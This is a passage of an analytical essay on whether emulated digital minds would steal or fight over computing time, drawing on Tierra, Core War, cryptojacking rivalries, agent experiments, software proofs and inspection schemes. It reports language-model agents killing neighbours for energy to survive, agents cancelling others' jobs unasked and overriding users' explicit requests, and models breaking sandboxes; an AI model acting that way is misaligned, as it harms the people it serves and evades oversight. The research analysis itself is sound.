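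No creature can kill another directly, because each has the sole right to write to its own block of memory. Killing would also gain the killer very little computing time. About 375 of the original creatures fill the memory. If one dies, the circle gets shorter and every survivor's turn comes round slightly sooner. Under the rule of proportional shares, the killer would get about 1/374 of the freed time, or less than 0.3 percent, and the other survivors would get the rest.

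However, creatures can read and run one another's code, and parasites usually evolve within the first few million instructions of a run. A parasite can arise when a single copying error makes a creature misjudge where its own code ends and produce a child of 45 instructions that lacks the code for copying. The child reproduces by running a neighbour's copying code in its own turns, so it takes no time from the neighbour and harms it only by competing with it. In runs that favour small creatures, parasites multiply until hosts become scarce. Most parasites then can't find copying code nearby, and the resulting errors move them up the reaper's list, so the hosts recover.

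Other creatures, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, do take computing time. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code keeps control and replaces the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite uses its turns to copy the hyper-parasite.

The hyper-parasite captures all of its victim's computing time without deleting anyone or controlling the allocator. A fixed quota removes the gain from deletion but doesn't protect against this. If Ann could get into Ben's program and make him work for her, she would gain all of his time, while the scheduler kept giving Ben exactly what he had paid for. In Tierra, only creatures that ran another creature's code were exposed to this. An emulation that installed a neighbour's software would take a similar risk.

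Hyper-parasites in Tierra captured the processors of parasites, drove them to extinction and took over the whole population. Ordinary parasites, which borrowed a neighbour's code, helped preserve variety among their hosts. When Ray switched mutation off and let 20 sizes of host compete, only the eight smallest were left after 30 million instructions. When he added one kind of parasite, 15 sizes of host survived a slightly longer run.

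The takeover left a population of close relatives. Among them appeared creatures of 61 instructions that could reproduce only beside one of their own kind, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. Sharing the work helped them become 24 percent shorter than the original creature. Then cheaters of 27 instructions settled between them and captured control as it passed. The cooperation resembles Oesterheld's expectation that selection would favour cooperation among near-copies, but the cheaters suggest that an outsider who gets in among such a group could easily exploit it.

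Ray didn't design any of this behaviour. "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," he told the University of Delaware Messenger. Theft of computing time can therefore arise without anybody intending it. But Ray's creatures can't foresee anything, so a mutation that captures a neighbour's turns will spread if it produces more copies now, even if a thinking creature would have expected revenge later. Tierra also has no penalty for theft, since a creature's position on the reaper's list depends only on age and errors.

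### Fixed turns in Core War

Core War, a game from 1984, allows the killing that Tierra rules out. Players write programs called warriors and load them into the memory of a simulated computer, where any warrior can overwrite any other. The last one running wins. The *Annotated Draft of the Proposed 1994 Core War Standard* (Strack and Durham, 1994) gives each warrior one instruction per cycle, however many processes it has started, and those processes take turns in the warrior's own queue. The simulated computer allocates processor time and enforces this fixed quota, so a warrior that destroys a rival still gets one instruction per cycle and captures none of the rival's share.

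In Core War, some warriors fill the memory with copies of themselves. According to Corewar Docs' *Strategies*, destroying some copies makes the others run faster, because fewer processes share the warrior's turns. The same happens in a Linux control group, so an outsider who deleted half of a clan of emulated minds with its own group would only speed up the other half.

Warriors in Core War take fixed turns but still attack each other, because players write them to win. In the condition for profitable deletion, *s* is zero, but *B*, the benefit apart from computing time, is winning the game.

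Players have also found ways to waste or take a rival's turns without killing it. One method is to make the rival start many useless processes, so that its useful ones rarely run. Warriors known as vampires divert a rival's processes into a trap, where those processes use the rival's turns to do the vampire's work. The hyper-parasite takes processor time in the same way, but vampires are designed to do it, and they operate under a strict quota of turns.

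In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write the warriors. The model wrote a program and then proposed changes to it, and the researchers' software kept the versions that fought best. In each round, they looked for a warrior that could defeat the winners of all earlier rounds.

Their scoring rule resembles proportional shares, although the turns stay fixed. A battle among *N* warriors awards *N* points at a steady rate, split equally among those alive at each moment. If two warriors both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one kills the other halfway through, the killer scores 1.5 and the victim 0.5. With ten warriors, one killing halfway through raises the score of the killer and every other survivor from 1 to only about 1.06.

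The model's first attempts defeated only 1.7 percent of human-written warriors on average. After evolution against one human-written opponent at a time, the resulting collection could defeat or tie with 96.3 percent of 294 such opponents. A single member of the collection could do so against only 27.9 percent, so an attack developed against one opponent usually failed against others. This supports the idea that varied designs slow an attacker down. But warriors evolved against a growing list of opponents became less specialised, and one defeated 80 percent of the human-written warriors.

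The best warriors tended to run many processes at once, probably because a rival has to stop every one of them. For the same reason, a clan with copies running in many places would be harder to wipe out than a single emulation.

Kumar and colleagues asked the language model for better warriors without giving it a choice about whether to fight, and it supplied them. The experiment therefore measures skill at attacking and gives no evidence that the model wants to attack. The warriors can't negotiate, and a warrior would gain nothing by holding back, because its behavior in one battle doesn't affect later ones.

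### Criminals who remove each other's mining software

People who mine cryptocurrency can expect to earn more if they do more calculations. Some criminals break into other people's servers and run mining software there, so that the owner pays for the hardware and electricity. If two groups get into the same server, each slows the other down.

Intezer's *War on the Cloud* (2019) describes how the Pacha Group, which had been hijacking servers to mine cryptocurrency since at least September 2018, used software that found and disabled other mining programs on those servers. Newer versions concentrated on the miners of a rival, the Rocke Group. *Hacking groups compete for cryptojacking cloud-based infrastructure* (2019), published the same month by CERT-EU, the European Union's computer emergency team, adds that Rocke had been trying to kill competing miners since at least April 2018. Pacha's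 software also blocked the network connections of Rocke's miners, and both groups could disable the security products of several cloud companies.

The server's ordinary operating system was the allocator, and a group could gain by removing a rival without changing how the system divided processor time. Suppose the owner's work needs 20 percent of the processor and two miners share the remaining 80 percent equally. If one miner removes the other, its share doubles from 40 to 80 percent. With three programs on the machine, the simple formula for proportional shares would give the attacker only half of the freed time. The attacker gets all of it because the owner's work already has as much time as it can use.

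That could happen among emulations too. If Ann's neighbours already run as fast as their hardware allows and don't want to make copies, they have no use for Ben's time, so Ann might get all of it even on a crowded machine. Having many neighbours protects Ben only if they want more computing time themselves.

These attacks paid because, once a group had written the software, removing a rival from one more server took almost no extra effort, so *K* was close to zero. The expected penalty, *F*, rose very little, because the group already risked prison for breaking in and the rival could hardly go to the police. A small prize was therefore enough. Cisco Talos, a security research group, estimated that Rocke and several similar groups had made hundreds of thousands of dollars between them.

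The server's owner could cut short the winning group's use of the processor. Intezer advised owners to restore an infected machine from a backup or replace it with a new server, which would take the processor away from both groups.

Unlike Ray's creatures, the people behind these miners could foresee punishment and make deals. Two groups could in principle have divided the servers and saved the effort of fighting, but no court would have enforced the agreement, and either group could have secretly broken it. The case is therefore good evidence that people will fight over computing time where nobody enforces ownership.

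It is much weaker evidence about places where somebody does. Everyone involved had already chosen to steal computing time, and the miners had no legal right to it. A removed miner also suffers nothing, and its operators can install it again elsewhere. Rival operators had no reason to spare it out of sympathy, whereas an emulation might hold back if it knew the person it was about to delete.

### Language models that could kill for energy

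Language models can at least discuss punishment, promises and other people's interests. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami put eight of them into a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1990s model in which simple agents gather food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and dies when it runs out. It can collect energy, reproduce, give energy to others or attack them. The researchers gave the agents no goal, but told each one that it could "attack and kill other agents" nearby to get their energy.

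In the harshest test, two agents using the same model started side by side with 20 units each and nothing to collect. An agent that stayed still could live for about 20 steps. If it killed its neighbour at once, it could live for about 40 before dying too, unless outside help arrived. The simulation's rules acted as the allocator and gave the killer everything the victim had left, so the share captured was 1.

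| Model | Trials with an attack | The same, when told it was a game | Trials with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is for the ordinary instructions. The middle column is for trials in which Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

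Every figure is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials. A model that never attacked in six trials could still have a true attack rate of nearly 40 percent. Even the fall in GPT-4o's rate from five trials in six to one in six could be chance, since a gap that large would turn up about 8 percent of the time if the extra sentence made no difference.

Some attackers explained themselves to their victims. "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack," one wrote. Masumori and Ikegami think the models have absorbed survival habits from human writing, and they take GPT-4o's milder behaviour in the "game" as a sign that its attacks were more than strategic play. The model may instead have been continuing the kind of story its instructions suggested, since starving characters have more reason to do desperate things than players in a game.

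A second experiment is evidence against a fixed wish to survive, at least in one model. The researchers told single agents to fetch a treasure that lay beyond a poisoned area and warned them that the poison would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of its trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time, although it had attacked its neighbour to stay alive in half of the earlier trials, when it had no task. Shulman's superorganisms would need members who accept death for a task, but such obedience could serve an attacking group just as well as a peaceful one.

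Attacks were less common when food was available. In runs of 1,000 steps with up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared energy often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1 mini reproduced often, shared little and did not attack. Scarcity seems to make attacks more likely, as one would expect from Hanson's account of emulations living close to eviction.

All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so their attack rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The set-up also left out most of what might keep a society peaceful. Agents remembered only their last three steps, too few for reputations to form. They could send messages, but nobody would enforce a promise or punish a killing. The "energy" was only a number in the simulation, and having more of it let an agent live longer but not think faster.

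### AI agents with one computing budget

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested more recent models on a more ordinary problem. They invented groups of 4 to 16 researchers, each with an AI agent and a list of jobs to run overnight on a simulated cluster. The jobs shared a budget of tokens (the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use) that was too small to run them all. Any agent could cancel anyone's job, but a log visible to everyone recorded who had cancelled it. In the main version of the test, the agents could also message one another.

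In one scenario, four researchers share a budget of 100 million tokens, but their jobs need 288 million in total. If all the jobs run as planned, they use 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in a little over five hours. Each job needs about fifteen hours, so none would finish. Someone has to cancel a job, and one of the four, Rosa, has told her agent that her work can wait.

The cluster's scheduler is the allocator, and the tokens saved by a cancellation stay in the common budget. Suppose an agent working for another researcher, Nadia, cancels Rosa's jobs at the start. The remaining jobs need 198 million tokens, including 72 million for Nadia's. If they use the budget in proportion to their needs, hers get 72/198, or about 36 percent, of the tokens Rosa's would have used.

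Agents using GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut down other people's jobs 3.9 to 7.1 times per run without first reaching agreement with the owner's agent or notifying it. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did. An AI model judged which cases counted, and nobody compared its judgments with a human's.

Runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario, so these figures are not a simple measure of aggression. This pattern makes sense if the budget is wasted unless somebody cancels. Restraint could therefore reduce the amount of valuable work completed. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, and only 7 percent when the agents couldn't message one another. A single Opus 5 agent working for everybody achieved 64 percent.

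Larger teams did worse partly because most of their members did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the proportion of agents that took any action fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. Bystanders under proportional shares have a similar reason to leave a deletion to somebody else, but here the passive agents failed to make cancellations that would have helped the whole group.

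Results improved at every team size when a leader with no jobs of its own directed the other agents. In a related test, four agents had to share one or two testing machines to get software changes approved before a deadline. But Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well there without a leader as with one. That gives some support to Hanson's view that clear rules can replace much of the shared purpose of a superorganism, although these agents had no reason to dispute the order.

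Another test resembles an orderly eviction. Agents tried to book urgent patients into a clinic whose calendar was full, so each had to move a routine patient to another appointment. Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. They booked both patients properly in 70.5 percent of cases, and in 95.3 percent with firmer instructions. With those instructions they did better than a single agent that lacked them. An eviction system run by such agents might fail because they were too reluctant to move anybody, though the usual worry is that they would be too willing.

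Opus 5 agents showed less restraint when they edited a shared food order or travel booking. In 72 percent of runs, at least one of them overrode another person's explicit request. Messages often reached the agent placing the order too late, which may explain some of these edits. Still, a model that never cancels a stranger's job may disregard a stranger's interests in other tasks. Paliskara and colleagues also cite research by Anthropic in which agents with incompatible goals readily escalated into a turf war.

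Cancelling a job differs from deleting a mind because the agent that submitted the job keeps running and can submit it again, though it loses its progress. The agents were also working for their users and had no computing time to gain for themselves. They could make agreements, but the only penalty for breaking one was a line in the log. Every agent knew that its name would appear there, and the researchers did not run the same scenarios with anonymous cancellations, so we can't tell from their results whether Opus 5 left other people's jobs alone because somebody might find out.

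## Whether ownership of computing time can be enforced

A log of who cancels each job protects ownership only if nobody can alter the log or act under a stolen identity. In arguing for peace, Hanson assumes that somebody can provide this protection at a reasonable price. The argument for conflict assumes that attackers will usually defeat this protection, which is why Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the danger of emulation depends on how easy computing time is to steal.

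Protection doesn't have to be perfect, but an emulation has to pay for it from the same thin surplus that covers losses from theft. If it earns 5 percent more than its costs, it can lose up to 47 of every 1,000 hours it has paid for and still break even. If guards and security software add 2 percent to its costs, it can lose only 28.

### What each technical defence protects

| Defence | The mind's state | Its running | Its computing time |
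|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation between programs | Protected from neighbours | Protected from neighbours | Protected if neighbours can't reach the allocator |
| Proved-correct software | As far as the proof goes | As far as the proof goes | As far as the proof goes |
| Hardware that reports what it is running | Backers can check the machine before sending the mind | Reveals tampering but can't stop it | Reveals tampering but can't stop it |
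| Encryption while running | Protected even from the machine's owner | Not protected | Not protected |
| Backups on separate machines | Protected up to the last save | Not protected | Not protected |
| Control of power and premises | Protected from physical theft | Protected from physical interference | Can be taken back from an intruder |

Isolation means the operating system or the processor keeps one program out of another's memory. It fails if a program exploits a flaw in the barrier, and it doesn't stop an administrator. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic found that a Claude model could occasionally write a crude attack on the Firefox browser. The attacks worked only because the testers had removed the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what a hijacked program can reach. According to Anthropic's product page *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, the company's later model Mythos Preview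 was the first to consistently break through the sandboxes of browsers and operating systems. Cloud companies separate their customers with virtual machines, a different barrier, so this doesn't show that Mythos Preview could get from Ann's rented machine into Ben's.

Some chips hold a secret key and use it to sign a description of the software the machine has started. Ben's backers could check this description before sending him to a machine. They would learn which allocator was running, but not whether it had flaws. The method fails if somebody extracts the key, which is easier with physical access to the chip, or if the manufacturer signs false keys. If Ann restarts the machine with her own allocator, the backers will find out at their next check, but the chip won't stop her from using the processors.

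*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Sandberg's suggestion that encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant hardware might protect emulations. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), from the amateur newsletter Dragonsphere Report, quotes a programmer who had built an encrypted neural network and found that the technique either limits which calculations are possible or makes them extremely slow. Even a tenfold slowdown would raise the cost of an hour's experience from $40,000 to $400,000. Encryption would stop Ann from stealing Ben's skills, but she doesn't need to read his mind to delete him and take his half of the machine.

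Each backup is also another copy that a kidnapper could steal. Suppose that in any year a stored copy has a 5 percent chance of being destroyed and a 1 percent chance of being stolen, independently of the others. If Ben keeps three copies instead of one, his chance of losing every backup in a year falls from 5 percent to one in 8,000, but the chance that a thief gets at least one rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent. If he fears slavery more than death, he might prefer a single copy. He could also encrypt the copies and divide the key among several friends. This takes much less computation than encrypting a running mind, because a backup doesn't have to run while encrypted.

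Whoever controls the building can cut the power, reinstall clean software and restart Ben from a backup, even after every software defence has failed. But if an emulation rents its hardware, the landlord has that control and may be the thief. Sandberg suggested that emulations should have legal protection for their hardware or own it outright, since it is in a sense their body. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, the 10,000 to 40,000 H100s that one emulation might need would cost $250 million to $1 billion, so few early emulations could buy their own hardware.

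If isolation and proofs worked and the hardware could be trusted, a thief would have to enter the building or bribe someone inside. Ownership of computing time would then be about as secure as ownership of a factory. That would remove much of the danger, because the argument for expecting conflict relies heavily on theft from a distance.

### What proofs can now cover

Testing tries a program on some inputs, while a formal proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. Until recently, proofs took so much work that almost nobody wrote them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, an operating system core with 8,700 lines of code. Proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day for each line of code.

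Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published in October 2026, describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, started from existing tests that feed unusual inputs to the libraries. For 239 of these test programs, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It also fixed bugs it found, but it failed on some programs.

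The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look somewhat better than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires, whereas Claude's proofs show that programs don't crash or break memory rules. An allocator could meet both of those conditions and still give all of Ben's time to Ann. Claude's proofs also assume a program that does one thing at a time on a single modelled machine, but an emulation's allocator would have to coordinate thousands of processors. Even so, such a fall in cost makes it much more plausible that somebody could prove a whole allocator correct before the first emulation exists.

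The proofs are also getting closer to the machines people use. Claude's were for RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers an entire run of a Linux program on x86, which is harder to model but far more common. Like Claude's proofs, it applies to the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

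AI models sometimes invent steps in an argument, but this does little harm in a formal proof because, as Kleppmann points out, a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the Anthropic project at a billion lines of proof, which nobody will ever read, but people need to read only the statement being proved and the assumptions behind it.

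Most of the remaining risk lies in what the proof states and what it assumes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easy to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove and how to model the system. Suppose a proof shows that Ben gets half the processor cycles in every second. Ann could still slow him down by flooding the links between chips, which limit brain simulations more than the processors do. Ben would get all his cycles but spend most of them waiting for data. A proof that only the administrator can change his share wouldn't help him either if Ann had the administrator's password. The specification would also have to require his backers' signature for any change.

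### Whether AI favours the attacker

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. The organisations were to use the model to secure their own software, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

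*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as different skills. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on an index of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from three to thirteen months.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But they were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

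Finding flaws helps owners as well as thieves, because owners can repair the flaws they find. Epoch AI's firmest result is about exploiting flaws, which mainly helps thieves, although defenders can use a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. The curl result is more encouraging for defenders, because it suggests that repeated searching can leave a program with few flaws that current models can find. An allocator could be small and stable enough to search in the same way.

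The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* records a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But the journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and a data centre full of emulations would presumably be well defended. The results date from April and already underestimate what AI models can do, because Anthropic released a modestly stronger successor, Mythos 5, in June.

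Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders. As Martin (2026) summarises his argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, an attacker's program can check whether a break-in has worked. Defenders often have no such check, and they have to work on live systems, where a bad repair can do as much damage as an attack. So a person has to weigh each defensive step, while an attacker can let the AI run unsupervised. Operators of emulations would have to be even more careful, since a bad repair could stop every emulation running on the machine.

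Proofs of software security answer half of this argument. When a checker accepts a proof, the defender's AI gets as clear a signal of success as the attacker's AI gets from a working break-in. But someone still has to install the proven software on machines that are running emulated people.

Proofs also don't protect against stolen passwords. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Yet by late September, nobody had seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of fixes from software makers.

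Galina Antova, who runs the security company Kai, is more hopeful. In *AI Could Give Defenders The ‘Permanent Advantage’ Within 18 Months* (Alspach, 2026), she says defenders could gain a permanent lead if organisations invest in faster defence. Her company sells automated defence, so she has an interest in the forecast. She agrees with Chismon that attackers are ahead now. If emulation is decades away, the present balance matters less than the long-run one. That will probably favour defenders for small programs that rarely change, because each repair or proof leaves attackers fewer opportunities. There is much less reason to expect the same for passwords and the people who hold them.

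### Inspectors who forget what they saw

Good software on Ben's machine can't reassure a country that suspects its neighbour of running stolen minds. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams for such rivals. Each rival would contribute copies of its own loyal emulations, and the team would work inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. Any member could raise the alarm independently, so a violator would have to corrupt them all. The team's messages would be short and public, which makes it hard to hide codes in them. The members would also return regularly to a saved state, so a country could admit them without fearing they would pass on its secrets. Shulman had treaties on dangerous technology in mind, but the same team could compare who has paid for each machine with who is running on it.

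The messages would have to be very short. If an inspector can send only "violation" or "no violation", at a fixed time, each inspection leaks at most one bit of information. Stealing a 128-bit key would take at least 128 inspections, and about half of the reports would be false. A single message of 30 freely chosen letters could carry the whole key.

Resetting inspectors every evening also makes small, repeated thefts harder to detect. If a thief takes one hour in thirty, each day's records may look like ordinary error, and the inspectors can't remember that earlier errors were in the same direction. They would need a public running total that is kept through the resets.

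Bostrom and Shulman want inspection to cover any hardware that can house a digital mind, including private computers, because an owner could imprison or murder minds there unseen. Their inspector would have full access to the machine, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories. Its code could be open source so that everyone could verify how it works, but a criminal could then run the inspector at home and rearrange his machine until the inspector found nothing. Bostrom and Shulman also acknowledge that encryption might make some things easier to hide.

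Rivals would have to trust the inspector's design, too. If two states build it together, the one with better programmers might hide a weakness that the other can't find. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side could design the inspector and the more skilled side check it, but this works only if the less skilled side can design a good enough one. If proofs were easy to produce, the less skilled side might benefit, because it could demand a proof and run its own checker. It would still need a precise statement of what a good inspector does, which is much harder to write than a rule for dividing processor time.

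How intrusive inspections would be depends on the hardware. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips for one emulation would use 7 to 28 megawatts, which would be hard to hide in a private home. Chomanski suggests that monitoring energy use might reveal secret laboratories. Inspectors of early emulations could therefore watch only large data centres. If an emulation ever fits on a desktop computer, they would have to inspect private computers too. Other AI systems need far less hardware, so enforcing a rule that protected every digital mind would require such inspections much sooner.

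### Protectors that emulations could leave

Chomanski distrusts any single protector of emulations. He considers licensing the people who create emulations, monitoring how they treat them and punishing abuse, but argues that the officials in charge would be as self-interested as the people they oversaw. He cites studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He sees the same weakness in Sandberg's proposal to give emulations ownership of their hardware, because somebody would have to enforce that ownership.

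He would rather let emulations buy protection from competing agencies, or choose their citizenship and pay taxes to whichever state treats them best. An agency that served its clients badly would lose them. Agencies would also have a reason to look for mistreated emulations elsewhere, since each would be a potential customer.

The plan assumes that emulations earn enough to pay an agency, but with a surplus of 5 percent they could not buy much. An early emulation that lived on a sponsor's money would have to accept the sponsor's choice of agency. Leaving is also harder for an emulation than for a human tenant. Ben's state would take three to five days to send over one fast line, and an agency that controls his allocator could refuse to send it. An agency might also find it cheaper to rob another agency's clients than to guard its own. The agencies would then need a common court, which would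 bring back the single enforcer that Chomanski wanted to avoid. He calls his proposals schematic and leaves many details open.

A paused or deleted emulation can't switch agencies or complain. Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of emulated animals, which can't sign contracts, and keep part of the damages. Extending this to human emulations might help, because Ann would then face a penalty for deleting Ben even if he had no friends and no backup. Chomanski warns that the plaintiffs would profit from abuse, so some might welcome it.

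### If the enforcer becomes the tyrant

Inspectors with enough power to stop every theft could also rule everyone, and Shulman himself warns of "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Human tyrannies depend on officials who grow old, have doubts and sometimes refuse orders to shoot. A government with emulated police could restore them to a saved state every evening, erasing their doubts before they could act on them.

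The danger of a permanent tyranny grows with time because nobody could undo it. If a monitoring system has a 1 percent chance of turning into one in each decade, the chance is about 10 percent over a century and 40 percent over five centuries. Thefts of computing time might do great harm over the same period, but the survivors could still change the rules. Bostrom and Shulman would put autonomous security forces under the joint control of several parts of society. This should lower the risk per decade, though nobody knows by how much.

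Ownership of computing time can be enforced without reading anyone's mind. A meter that recorded which programs ran, for how long and whose time they used would reveal the theft if Ann took Ben's half of the machine. But if she took over Ben himself, as Ray's hyper-parasites did with their victims, the meter would show Ben using his own hours. To detect that, someone would have to know what Ben would want if he were free.

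Ben's backup might be the best judge of whether he has been enslaved. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state of a mind could approve or veto later changes to it. If Ben's friends ran last year's backup for an hour, it could question the present Ben and raise the alarm if it found he had been enslaved. That would cost tens of thousands of dollars at present estimates, but it wouldn't give the state access to anyone's thoughts. Meters and backups together would miss some crimes that a full inspector would catch, but that is probably better than risking a permanent tyranny.

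### What would settle the question

A public contest could test whether technical safeguards can prevent the theft of computing time. Somebody would build an allocator for thousands of processors, publish a proof that no program can gain or lose time without the owner's signature, and offer a large reward to anyone who steals an hour. If the best AI systems failed for several years, remote theft would look preventable. If they kept exploiting new omissions in the specification after each correction, proving that an allocator meets its specification would not be enough to prevent theft.

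Insurance prices would be a better guide to losses outside a contest. Cloud customers already lose computing time to criminals who install cryptocurrency-mining software. If insurers would cover all such losses for 1 or 2 percent of the price of the time, an emulation with a 5 percent surplus could pay the premium out of that surplus, but it couldn't if the premium were 10 percent. Insurers might also refuse to cover attacks that hit many customers at once, which would suggest that shared flaws were still a serious danger even if ordinary thefts had become rare.

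If Chismon is right, successful attacks will become more common as attackers adopt AI. A clear rise in 2027 would support his argument. If attacks stay rare, that would be only weak evidence against it, because attackers may be saving the flaws they have found for later.

Tests of tamper-resistant chips would show whether tenants who rent computing time can be protected from the landlord who controls the hardware. If researchers with physical access to a chip keep extracting its keys, only those who control a building effectively own the computing time inside it, regardless of the terms of their tenants' leases.

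The main evidence about institutions would be whether rival states ever let joint inspectors into their data centres, and whether a state is penalised when its own nationals on the inspection team report it. It would also matter whether a legislature could vote to abolish the inspectors and whether they would then leave.

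## When digital minds would strike and when they would bargain

Even where nobody can enforce ownership of computing time, a group of digital minds that could rob another may do better to bargain with it, because a bargain avoids the losses that both sides would suffer in a fight. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon makes the same observation about states. He asks why two states that know a war will bring losses don't agree in advance on terms that both would prefer to fighting.

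### What a bargain saves

Suppose Ann's copies and Ben's copies compete for 100 units of computing time. If they fight, the winner takes everything, each side has an even chance of winning, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. Each side can therefore expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 units from a fight. Both sides prefer any share above 40 units to a fight, so both would accept an equal split, or 45 for one and 55 for the other.

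When one side is stronger, the terms change, but there is still a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Let *p* be the chance that Ann's copies win, and let *a* and *b* be the losses that Ann's and Ben's copies would suffer from the fighting itself. Ann's copies would accept no less than 100*p* − *a*, and Ben's no less than 100(1 − *p*) − *b*. These minimums add up to 100 − *a* − *b*, which is always less than 100. If Ann's copies had a 70 percent chance of winning and each side's losses stayed at 10, Ann's copies would accept no less than 60 units and Ben's no less than 20, which leaves 20 units to bargain over.

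Fearon finds three reasons why rational sides might fight anyway. Each side may have private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it. They may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Or they may be fighting over something they can't divide.

Computing time is easy to divide, because a scheduler can share it out in milliseconds. Control of the allocator is harder to share, but the two groups could take turns or require signatures from both for any change. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families.

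The need to survive can make even computing time indivisible. If each group needs 60 of the 100 units to keep its members running and cares about nothing else, no split saves both. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) points out that a lottery with the same odds as the war would still be better, because it avoids the damage. In the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) imagines two countries that trust the same war simulator and let one simulated war decide who gets a territory.

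The group that lost the lottery would face deletion, like the Alices whose savings have run out, so it would have little reason not to fight. Powell therefore treats indivisible goods as a problem of trust, because the two sides could hold a fair lottery but neither can count on the other to accept the result.

### Hidden strength

Overconfidence can make a bargain impossible. Suppose Ann's copies and Ben's copies would each lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. If each side believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each demands at least 60 of the 100 units, so no split satisfies both. A split can satisfy both only if their two estimates add up to no more than 120 percent.

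Two rational sides with the same information should agree on the odds, so Fearon asks why they don't share what they know. One reason is that a side can get better terms by exaggerating its strength, and another is that it may lose an advantage by revealing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's military. Japan couldn't correct them by announcing how good its forces were, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining its plans might have kept it from winning.

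This problem is worse for attacks on computers than for weapons like tanks, which a state can parade and still use later. If Ann's copies have found an unknown flaw in the software that guards Ben's machines, they can prove it only by revealing the flaw or using it, and Ben's copies can then repair it.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein expects such disagreements to be especially likely between people and AI systems of roughly human ability. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, he notes that there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from and nobody knows how to estimate the chance of victory from a benchmark score. People may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so never consider bargaining with them. Two groups of emulations would understand each other more easily, since both think like humans. But even close copies might not know what flaws the other side had discovered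 since they diverged.

Emulations might also inherit human overconfidence. Fearon knows of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their military chances because the other side refused to back down. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that good AI advice could make rivals less likely to overestimate their strength. An adviser that forgot what it had seen, like Shulman's inspectors, could examine both sides' secrets and report only the odds. Even the odds would reveal something, because if Ben's chances suddenly fell, his copies would know to look for a new flaw.

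Private information explains how wars start better than it explains why they last. Powell cites a count of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, of which 70 lasted at least five years. After five years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. Powell's explanation for long wars is that neither side can rely on the other's promises.

### When striking first pays

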